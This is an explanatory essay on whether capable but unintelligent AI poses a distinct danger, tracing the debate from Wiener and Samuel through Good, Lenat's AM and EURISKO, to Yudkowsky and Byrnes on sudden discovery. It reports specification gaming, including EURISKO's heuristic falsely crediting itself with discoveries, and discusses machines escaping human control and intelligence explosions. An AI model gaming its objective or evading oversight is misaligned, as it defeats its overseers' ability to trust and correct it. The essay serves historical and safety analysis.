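# Whether AI systems that match human performance without human intelligence pose a distinct danger

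## What the question asks

Stockfish is a free chess program that plays better than any human. Its developers say this is true of version 18 even on old or low-end hardware, and on the fastest machines the program can examine more than 500 million positions a second. In their tests, version 19 gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength calculated from game results. Stockfish can also play Fischer Random Chess, which shuffles the starting squares of the pieces, but it can do little else. It cannot play draughts or understand a newspaper report of a game it has won, and further training on chess would not teach it to do either.

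Scientists have argued since 1960 over whether machines that match or beat people at a task, but lack the general human ability to learn and understand, pose a distinct danger. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the question in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that even machines that do not surpass human intelligence often "transcend man in the performance of tasks", and he thought that this alone could make them dangerous. Arthur Samuel, an American computer scientist, replied in the same journal four months later that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. Later writers also worried that a machine that teaches itself might suddenly find the mechanisms of intelligence.

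### Performance and intelligence

Performance is how well a system does on a given task, whatever produces the result. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and use them in unfamiliar situations, which is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's formal definition. By these definitions, the chess engine Stockfish performs at a superhuman level but has almost no intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a related distinction between performance and competence.

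In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) reserve "general intelligence" for the ability to apply one core set of mental resources to many different tasks. By this definition, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017, because the person can apply the same abilities to a much broader set of tasks. Speed and arithmetic are irrelevant to the comparison. They concluded that chess and Go, long regarded as tests of intellect, do not require general intelligence.

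The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. By that definition, a chess program has a very narrow intelligence. They also argue that any ranking of minds on a single scale involves arbitrary choices, because there are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. If intelligence has no single scale, a machine cannot cross a "human level" at one identifiable moment. Neither a foolish mistake nor a brilliant result on one test proves whether a system has broad ability.

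### How machines learn

Most modern learning systems contain a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to improve the outputs by some measure. Three kinds of training matter for the dispute.

A network that learns from human examples receives a situation and what a person did in it, such as a chess position and the move a master chose. Training adjusts the network's numbers to bring its answer closer to the master's. This method needs many human examples.

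Reinforcement learning works without the examples. The system tries something and receives a reward, a number that it is trained to increase. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training makes the system more likely to repeat choices that led to higher reward. People decide what to reward, but they don't need to know how to achieve it.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the learner. The opponent improves as the learner does, so the learner can keep learning from the games, and the system produces its own training data. The best-known example is DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which started with random moves and was given only the rules of each game. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese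 chess) within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each. AlphaZero is therefore a self-learning system, meaning that it improves from its own trials or self-generated data rather than from examples made by people.

AlphaZero's training method was general, but each game required a fresh round of training and yielded a separate network. The survey *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, though it still credits AlphaZero with a form of general learning, limited to three games. So a claim about the intelligence of a self-learning system may be about the training procedure or about the player it produces, and the two can differ a great deal.

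A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Repeating this step produces sentences, computer code or a plan. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. Its error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is close to zero if the model gave that token a high probability and large if it gave it a very low one. Training lowers the average error across the text. Developers then train the model further, using chosen examples of good answers and reinforcement learning.

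People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, attributes the power of language models almost entirely to imitating human text, and sees existing human knowledge as their natural limit. A commenter on the essay at LessWrong objected that reinforcement learning can take a strong pretrained model beyond what people can solve. For instance, software that checks mathematical proofs can reward a correct proof that nobody had found before.

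### What people put in

Every system described so far depends on five human-specified inputs: the objective, the data, the environment or rules, the learning algorithm, and the decision to run it. The content of these inputs varies from system to system.

| Input | AlphaZero | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win the game | Predict the next token; later, earn a reward that developers define |
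| Data | No human games; the program generates its own | A large body of mostly human text, then selected examples |
| Environment or rules | The rules of chess, shogi or Go | The conversations, programming tasks, tests and tools that developers set up |
| Learning algorithm | Self-play reinforcement learning | Training on prediction error, then reinforcement learning |
| Decision to run it | Researchers choose the game and start the training | A developer pays for and launches each training run |

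Training data doesn't have to come directly from people. The Stockfish developers train their networks on data from another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, and call that data essential. People set this up, but grandmasters didn't have to annotate the positions.

### The sudden-discovery argument

The sudden-discovery argument holds that a self-learning system, or a small research effort, could quickly hit on the mechanisms of general intelligence and pass from unimpressive to superhuman. It has five premises:

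1. General intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm compact enough for a small group to discover.
2. Existing systems, language models included, do not contain that core.
3. A self-learning system or a small group of researchers can find it without the resources of a large industry.
4. A system built on the core will look unimpressive for most of its development.
5. Very little further work separates the first impressive version from one far above human ability.

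If all five hold, the jump could come with little warning.

Byrnes gives the fullest recent statement, and his evidence for the first premise is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet that one design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rockets, none directly connected to life on the African savannah. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. Nobody yet knows how it works. There are dozens of theories, but the simulations built on some of them are toy models with no practical use. He takes this as a sign that the important insight is still missing.

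He bases the fourth and fifth premises on the comparison with AlphaZero. A language model gets human-level material from its training text almost at once. A system that does not imitate has to learn from nothing, and for a long time it will do less than language models already can. But once it reaches human understanding, nothing obvious would stop it from improving further. AlphaZero likewise needed a great deal of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to pass it. Engineers could then make the system faster and larger, and run more copies of it. He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of research would take such a system from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's in essentially every field. The scenario AI-2027, which starts from language models, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes also guesses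 that training could run on something like a single gaming graphics card.

In an older version, machines do more of the discovering. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed starting from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times as much, but that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and he expected science to develop explosively from that point. Byrnes's argument does not need this last step, because he thinks machines able to improve their own design would arrive only after the decisive jump and would shorten an already short period.

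Each premise could be false independently of the others, and readers who responded to *Foom and Doom 1* disputed different ones. One wrote that several rival network designs now match the standard one without clearly beating it, which suggests that progress comes mostly from scale and that there is no compact secret to discover. Another suspected that the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a language model, so the missing part would be an addition to existing models rather than a fresh start. A third asked why anyone should expect the discovery within five or ten years when neuroscience has not made it after a much longer time.

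### The dependence argument

The dependence argument holds that human-specified inputs bound what a machine can do. It runs as follows:

1. A machine has no purposes of its own. It follows the objective that people gave it, or lesser objectives derived from that one by rules that people wrote.
2. Its conclusions follow from the data and the program that people supplied.
3. Its skill holds only in the environment, or under the rules, for which people prepared it.
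4. It does not take up a new way of learning, or a new field to learn in, until people instruct it to.
5. A jump to general intelligence will therefore not happen unprompted.

Samuel put most of this into a few lines of his 1960 reply. Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He held that the intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by specified rules. The premise about data appears in Burck's *Will the Computer Outwit Man* (*Fortune*, 1964), which describes a computer's conclusions as the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still hold a form of the first premise, that makers impose an AI system's goals on it, whereas a living thing's goals arise from the organism itself. The chess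 network that cannot play Go is a standard illustration of the third premise.

Much depends on what "put in" means. In a weak sense, the inputs determine the output, as the axioms of geometry determine its theorems. This is close to a truism about computers, and it doesn't limit how surprising the output may be. In a strong sense, a machine can produce only what its makers already knew or foresaw. Wiener had attacked the slogan before Samuel used it, because he saw people conclude from it that they could interfere with a machine at any time. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but argued that they might not do so before the machine had finished. The conclusion about general intelligence requires a sense between the weak and the strong, in which a machine may surprise its makers within the kind of task they set but will not go beyond that kind of task.

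The two arguments also conflict less often than their supporters suggest. If researchers look for the core of intelligence and find it, people will have prompted the discovery, but it may still be sudden. Someone could accept every premise of the dependence argument and expect this to happen. The arguments directly contradict each other on whether a self-learning system could find the core of intelligence while pursuing a narrower objective that people had given it.

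### Three claims and one test

Both arguments concern whether machines will become intelligent. The debate about danger contains three claims that writers often run together:

- Capable but unintelligent systems may suddenly become intelligent, and the danger lies in what follows.
- Such systems are dangerous while they remain unintelligent.
- Such systems are no more dangerous than other tools.

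Wiener's main argument in 1960 supported the claim about machines that stay unintelligent. He argued that when a machine acts faster than people can follow, their criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant. A proof that no machine will ever make a sudden jump would not answer this worry, and would not by itself show that the machines are ordinary tools. Wiener himself once held something close to the tool claim. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, recalled that in 1952 Wiener had thought the machine threatened people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

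To count as distinct, the danger must differ from three more familiar ones. The first is faulty automation, in which a machine does not do what its builders designed it to do, for example because a sensor fails or the code contains an error. The second is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses a working machine to do harm. The third is a machine with full human-like intelligence, which would understand its situation broadly and might pursue ends that conflict with its owners'. A distinct danger would come from a machine that works as designed, that nobody intends to use for harm, and that lacks the general understanding needed to plot against people or to notice that something has gone wrong.

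Wiener's example of a learning machine that controls the launch of weapons seems to fit. Nobody can train the machine on real nuclear wars, so it learns from war games, whose rules define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country. This could happen without any malfunction or enemy tampering, and a general with ordinary understanding would have seen that the result was not a victory.

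This danger is hardest to distinguish from the danger of faulty automation. A defender of Samuel could argue that people wrote bad rules, which are a fault like any other. Wiener's case is distinct only if the machine's learning or level of performance makes such a fault harder to find, or to stop in time, than the same fault in an ordinary program.

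## 1950 to 1984: the first learning programs and the first dispute

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about a slogan that was more than a century old by 1960. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She wanted to discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers and was not considering machines that learn.

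Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered two readings of her remark. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain human work is new either, since it may have grown from a seed planted by teaching. The other was that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that his machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, who assume that anyone who grasps a fact also grasps all its consequences at once.

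Turing went on to propose a learning machine. People could write a program for a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and teach it with rewards and punishments. The rules for learning would stay fixed, while the lesser rules the machine picked up would be temporary. Turing used this distinction to explain how a machine could learn even though its rules settle in advance how it will react to anything. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine.

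The same paper contains an early form of the sudden-discovery argument, in which Turing compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if it is above that size. Turing suggested that most human minds are below the critical size for ideas, and asked whether a machine could be above it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. He had taught one "child machine" a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a success.

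### How the checkers program learned

Better evidence came from IBM, where Arthur Samuel worked on machine learning in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote the program.

He had considered the more general approach of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought this should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks of the day compared poorly even with a flatworm's nervous system. He therefore wrote a highly organised program that could learn only certain specific things, and accepted that each new application would need new programming.

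The program chose a move in three steps:

1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty when captures were pending.
2. It scored each position at the end of these sequences with a weighted sum, *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …. Each *f* measured the difference between the two sides on one feature, such as mobility (the freedom to move), and each *w* set how much that feature counted.
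3. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. It then played the move with the best result.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores its search had given them. If it reached a stored position at the end of a later three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played the opening very well, but its middle game had hardly improved.

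The other kind, which Samuel called learning by generalisation, changed the weights. Errors in the scoring matter less the further ahead the program looks, so the program could use scores from look-ahead to correct its direct scores. It scored a position directly, played on, and compared that score with the one that look-ahead gave at its next turn. Samuel called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the first score had been too low, so the features that had counted in the machine's favour should have had more weight.

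For each feature the program kept a running average, *C*, of how well the feature agreed with delta:

*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*s* − *C*(old)) / *N*

Here *s* is 1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta and −1 if it had the opposite sign. *N* grows with use, from 16 to a maximum of 256. The feature with the highest average received a fixed maximum weight. Features with lower averages received half that weight, a quarter, and so on, depending on how far their averages were below the highest.

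The simplified example below has two adjustable features instead of sixteen, invented numbers, and equal pieces on both sides. The maximum weight is 4, and *N* is 16.

| Feature | Value in the position | *C* before | Weight before | *C* after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +3 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Control of the centre | −1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 |

With the old weights, the position scores 2 × 3 + 4 × (−1) = 2. Suppose look-ahead at the next turn gives 9, so delta is +7. Mobility was positive, like delta, and control of the centre was negative. The average for mobility therefore rises, the average for control of the centre falls, and the two features exchange weights. The same position would now score 4 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 10, which is much closer to 9. In the real program, about 20 moves in an average game led to a change of this sort.

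The program practiced through an early form of self-play. One copy of the player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes had left it stuck.

Samuel reported that in a first series of 28 games, the program played extremely poorly for the first seven. By the third group of seven, fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end observers called it a better-than-average player. Its learning was also erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now penalised positions for features it had once rewarded. Samuel made the changes more gradual,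 and a second series was much steadier. Even so, after 28 games the program had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel's program could beat him but was nowhere near superhuman, and its reputation soon outgrew its ability. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* describes him as a blind checkers champion from Stamford, Connecticut, while IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls him a self-described master. In 1965 the world champion won all four of his games against the program by mail. Two years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel wrote that an improved version still could not outplay masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he added that even players below master level had found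 ways to lead the later program into positions it played very badly. He called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

### Wiener's case against the slogan

Wiener built his 1960 article around these game-playing machines. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction they clearly played better than their programmer, and he concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He conceded that the list of features was rigid, but he saw originality in the machines' tactics and in how they weighted those features.

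The argument from checkers to danger depends on whether a person can tell when to intervene. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has working muscles but cannot stand up because they can't sense the position of their body. An operator may likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. A learning machine makes this worse, because its designer no longer follows many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

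Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory can do this while working as programmed, and it does not need to know what a bottle is for. Wiener advised people to be quite sure, before starting a machine they cannot stop in time, that its purpose is the one they really want. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had already warned in an unpublished draft of 1949 that machines would do what people asked of them and not what people ought to ask.

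But the bottle factory is a thought experiment, and it does not show that learning adds to the danger. A simple program with a fixed production target could ruin the owner just as well. The checkers program supports Wiener's narrower point that a machine's maker can lose track of why it selects one move over another. Wiener had no case in which this had caused harm. Real cases of capable systems pursuing a badly specified goal came much later.

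Some of Wiener's evidence about other machines was also weak. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, traced how claims about chess programs had become exaggerated. In 1959 Wiener told a philosophy meeting that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. The program behind that optimism lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice the following year. Dreyfus accepted that Samuel's program was a real success, so his critique weakens Wiener's argument only to a limited extent.

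Wiener confused matters by making a second argument in the same article. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence does not go with complete obedience. As machines worked at a "higher psychological level", he argued, they would come closer to ruling people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. This second argument is about the danger of intelligent machines, so it needs different evidence from the bottle factory example.

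### Samuel's reply

In September 1960, Samuel replied that a machine's output and its apparent intentions come from people. He was mainly answering the fear that machines would have wills of their own. In the extracts that Today in Science History reproduces, he argued that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

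Some of his colleagues readily accepted the second alternative. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs, argued that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Burck reported in 1964 that they thought genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterwards. If they were right, the outside causes of a machine's behaviour would not distinguish it from a person.

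The slogan has a weak sense, about where a behaviour comes from, and a strong sense, about whether anyone could have foreseen it. Testing each sense against the checkers program gives different results.

Samuel was largely right about the origins of his checkers program's behavior. He supplied the rules of the game, the learning procedure and 38 features, 16 of which were in use at any time. He had found no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own features. He also fixed one term by hand, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the program's goal. The program had no way to detect an error in that term. If its sign were reversed, Samuel wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and would only get better at it.

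His own paper is evidence against his claim about foresight. He wrote that the correct signs and weights of the other features were unknown when learning began. He thought nobody knew enough about checkers even to draw up a proper list of features. Some of those he included had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had found them more or less by accident. The weights followed from his rules and the games, but he had to run the program to learn what they would be.

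In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good suggested that people will tend to say a machine has exercised judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. Scientists at computing conferences used to repeat that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, except when it goes wrong, but Good thought this was becoming less convincing. His example was a program that proved the base angles of an isosceles triangle equal by showing that the triangle matches its mirror image. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof goes back to Pappus, around AD 300. The program had therefore not made a mathematical discovery, but Good's test depends on what programmers foresee, and they can fail to foresee an old proof.

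In a footnote, Samuel described a way his program could have satisfied its learning rule without learning checkers. The rule rewarded agreement between a position's score now and its score a little later, so the program could have scored something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then have made perfect predictions but played uselessly. The fixed term for pieces prevented this. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its authors did not intend. Samuel blocked it because he understood his program well enough to foresee it, whereas Wiener was concerned about machines whose makers do not understand them that well.

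Samuel's reply therefore refutes the claim that the checkers program had purposes of its own. But it barely addresses Wiener's example of the bottle factory, whose owner goes bankrupt even though the factory makes every bottle on his instruction.

### The dispute after 1960

Samuel later developed his view but kept its main point. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that people would write programs that changed their own rules, changed how they made those changes, and designed more powerful machines. But people would first have to show the machine how, and to do so they would need to understand even more than the machine. He said the machine beat him at checkers because of its memory, accuracy and speed. In his view, it used no technique unknown to people, and its analysis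 was detailed but unimaginative.

That explanation separates performance from intelligence as clearly as anything Wiener wrote. It also makes another of Samuel's claims hard to defend, that people must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than they are. Samuel understood the learning procedure, but he did not understand checkers well enough to beat the program.

He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He said too little was known about the brain's connections to build one, and he put the chance at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He expected people to gain more control over such a machine as they understood it better. Modern neural networks are not copies of the brain, but engineers built them without that understanding, because training sets the connections.

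Other people interviewed for the same article feared machines because they were unlike people. The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought that if machines thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he thought a computer's intelligence was shallowly motivated and directed at one problem to the exclusion of everything else. This did no harm in technical work, where success is fairly easy to define, but it mattered a great deal in social, military or moral decisions, where a human decision maker is expected to do the right thing in circumstances that nobody planned for. Neisser attributed the danger to the lack of human intelligence, so his argument is one of the earliest clear statements of a distinct danger.

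David Johnson and Arthur Kobler added in *Science* that military computers might react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide. Burck objected that such warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", which was fair in 1964. He also took comfort that experts had heard the warnings and were already studying the problem, but that is a reason for hope only if the study succeeds.

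Samuel wrote about Wiener again in March 1981, when an editor asked him to comment on a 1952 article by Wiener. Samuel (1981) had changed his mind about what computers could do. He now expected them to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them, and noted that they were about a million times faster than the brain. He still thought Wiener's fears about the danger were largely unjustified, and found it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see this. He wrote that Wiener's later writing showed an "almost paranoid obsession". In another draft he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

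Samuel endorsed Wiener's 1952 view that the machine endangered people only by embodying their own stupidity. But the bottle factory is an example of this, since its owner has asked for the wrong thing, so the two men were closer on this point than Samuel believed. In a later interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener himself said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". They still disagreed about whether speed and learning make human stupidity harder to correct, a question Samuel did not address in his comments of 1981. He could point to twenty years without a catastrophe, but over those years computers had rarely had the unsupervised control that Wiener described.

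### Good's lizard and the ultraintelligent machine

Good thought checkers was the wrong thing to look at. He argued that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the evolution needed to produce one was complete long before there were people. He therefore started from the small lizard, which is "totally unable to play draughts".

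Good used "latent intelligence" to mean what a mind could become with enough capacity and education, whatever it can do at present. The lizard's small brain holds it back. Samuel's program, by contrast, was skilled at one game but could not learn anything else. If Good was right, even years of improvement at games were a poor guide to how near machines were to general intelligence. Observers could also overlook a machine with high latent intelligence because it did nothing impressive.

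Good had little evidence. The costs he gave for going from the lizard to a baby, and from there to a baby Newton, are guesses about scale. He acknowledged that beyond a certain number of neurons, a brain might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", but he thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no low ceiling. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that it would all happen by 1978.

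Three years later he gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

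Good's definition implies that a machine that surpasses everyone at everything must surpass engineers at designing machines, but it does not establish how much better each new design would be. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, the process can slow down or stop. Because Good's argument starts from a machine that is already ahead of people in every field, it also leaves open whether a program that is good at one thing could improve its own methods until it was good at many. In the 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built programs that bear more directly on this question.

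### AM and EURISKO

Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford University, which he completed in 1976. The program searched for interesting mathematical ideas. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as set, list and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for what to try next. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples, related concepts and estimated worth. AM kept a list of possible jobs, took the one with the best reasons behind it, and applied the relevant heuristics, which could find examples, create a new concept or add jobs to the list.

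One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. After AM reached the idea of a number's divisors, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known the conjecture since 1742, and AM did not attempt proofs, but Lenat had not given it the concept of a prime, or even of a number.

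Then the discoveries became rare. The heuristics suited sets and were of little use in the number theory that AM had reached. Lenat concluded that a program moving into a new field needs new heuristics, and that it should discover them the same way it discovers concepts.

EURISKO, his next program, treated every heuristic as a concept, with slots for the conditions under which it applied, the actions it took, its past results and its worth. One heuristic was to try more specialised versions of any procedure that was occasionally useful but usually worthless. Since a heuristic is itself a procedure, this rule could apply to other heuristics and to itself. EURISKO would copy a heuristic, change a slot, try the copy on its current problem, and raise or lower the copy's worth according to the results.

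Self-modification soon caused a problem. Lenat found that one new heuristic had quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and at first he could not see why. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, which gave it undeserved credit. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, and EURISKO had no understanding of credit or deception. As Samuel would have said, the behaviour came entirely from Lenat's rules, but Lenat had not foreseen it.

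EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the science-fiction series *Traveller*. Players design a space fleet within a fixed budget, following rules that fill several booklets, and then fight other fleets. Lenat gave EURISKO the rules and let it test designs overnight in simulated battles. In the 1981 national tournament, experienced players brought fleets of large, mobile ships. EURISKO's fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different design. One of its tactics was to destroy its own damaged ships so they would not slow the fleet. Lenat stopped competing after the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won again.

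This closely resembles Wiener's war game. The rules defined victory, and the program found a way to satisfy them that experienced players had missed. A real admiral could not treat his own crews like that, but this fleet existed only on paper, so the upset was amusing.

Lenat contributed to EURISKO's wins. Every morning he looked through the night's results, removed bad ideas and encouraged promising ones. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won without the other. No independent measurement supports those figures, but they do rule out the claim that the program taught itself to defeat human experts without help.

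EURISKO also worked on computer-chip design and several other subjects, but its progress slowed as AM's had. Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, offered an explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its mathematical concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and it made new concepts mostly by making small changes to those programs. Lisp grew out of mathematical ideas about functions and lists, so a small change to a short Lisp program often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics.

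For example, the Lisp test for whether two lists are equal compares their first elements, then applies the same test to the rest of each list. If a random change deletes the comparison of first elements, the program checks only whether the lists run out at the same time, which means it tests whether they have the same length. The idea of number is a short step from there. One deletion led almost directly to one of the most important concepts in mathematics because Lisp was so well suited to the subject.

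AM lost this advantage as it moved further from its starting concepts, because the definitions of its concepts grew longer, and a small random change to a long program usually produces nonsense. The problem was worse for heuristics, since each took a good deal of Lisp to write and hardly any small change to that code produced another sensible heuristic. EURISKO used slots to try to make small changes meaningful again. This helped, but people had to design the slots, and new subjects needed new ones.

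In the same year, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much AM had done. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they argued that Lenat's published descriptions made the program seem simpler and more uniform than it was, and that some of its discoveries depended on special-purpose code.

Lenat and Brown's explanation is good evidence for the dependence argument. Much of AM's apparent ability to make discoveries came from a human choice of programming language, and the discoveries ran out where that choice stopped helping. The explanation is weaker evidence against sudden discovery in general, because EURISKO searched for better rules of thumb, whereas Byrnes's argument concerns a learning algorithm that could acquire knowledge from almost nothing. Still, the two programs showed that being able to rewrite its own methods doesn't guarantee that a program will keep improving.

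When Lenat built AM, he did not know how much he was building into it by writing it in Lisp. He and Brown found out only after years of work on both programs. Lenat decided that learning programs failed because they started with too little knowledge, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which people wrote out common-sense knowledge for a computer by hand.

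## 1997 to 2019: could intelligence be found suddenly?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched the tree of possible moves on very fast hardware and could do nothing else. Lenat's staff were still adding facts to Cyc. Neither system had much intelligence, and people disagreed about what was missing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson, who wrote a post called *I Heart Cyc*, thought that knowledge of the kind Cyc was collecting made up most of what a mind needs. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He thought it had no good way of thinking, and that faster hardware would not give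 it one.

### The step from ape to human

Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence, which Byrnes also used in his later restatement, was the biological similarity between apes and humans. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their brains are laid out similarly, though the human brain is about four times as large. Yudkowsky took the huge difference in ability as a hint that minds may have a critical threshold, where a few final changes turn a mediocre design into an extremely powerful one.

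He called the hint light because several million years leave time for many changes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his posts from the debate, he imagined how one improvement might have led to the next. In his guess, apes that modelled each other well became better at modelling themselves, which made language possible. Language then led to politics, in which those who could outwit the rest had an advantage. If something like this is true, engineers would have to find many improvements instead of one. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* proposed that language was the decisive step. That fits Hanson's view at least as well, since language lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned.

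In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued from the pace of human evolution that successive improvements to the brain had not become much harder. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Because evolution works blindly, by testing random changes, he expected researchers or programs that understood what they were changing to do much better. He admitted that the comparison was greatly oversimplified. It is evidence about how brains responded to natural selection, and engineers may face different obstacles.

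### Growth that feeds itself

Yudkowsky's second argument developed Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He tried to work out what determines how much better each new machine would be than the last.

In 2008 he used the example of a bond whose owner can spend the interest or reinvest it. If the owner spends it, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the rate and *t* is time. If the owner reinvests it, the total grows in proportion to what has already built up, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential curve *y* = *e*^(*mt*). People have improved their knowledge and tools for thousands of years with the same brains. A program that improved its own way of thinking would be like the owner who reinvests, because each improvement would help it make the next.

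A commenter objected that the equation shows very little, because *m* could be any number. If *m* is 0.01 a year, for example, doubling takes about 69 years.

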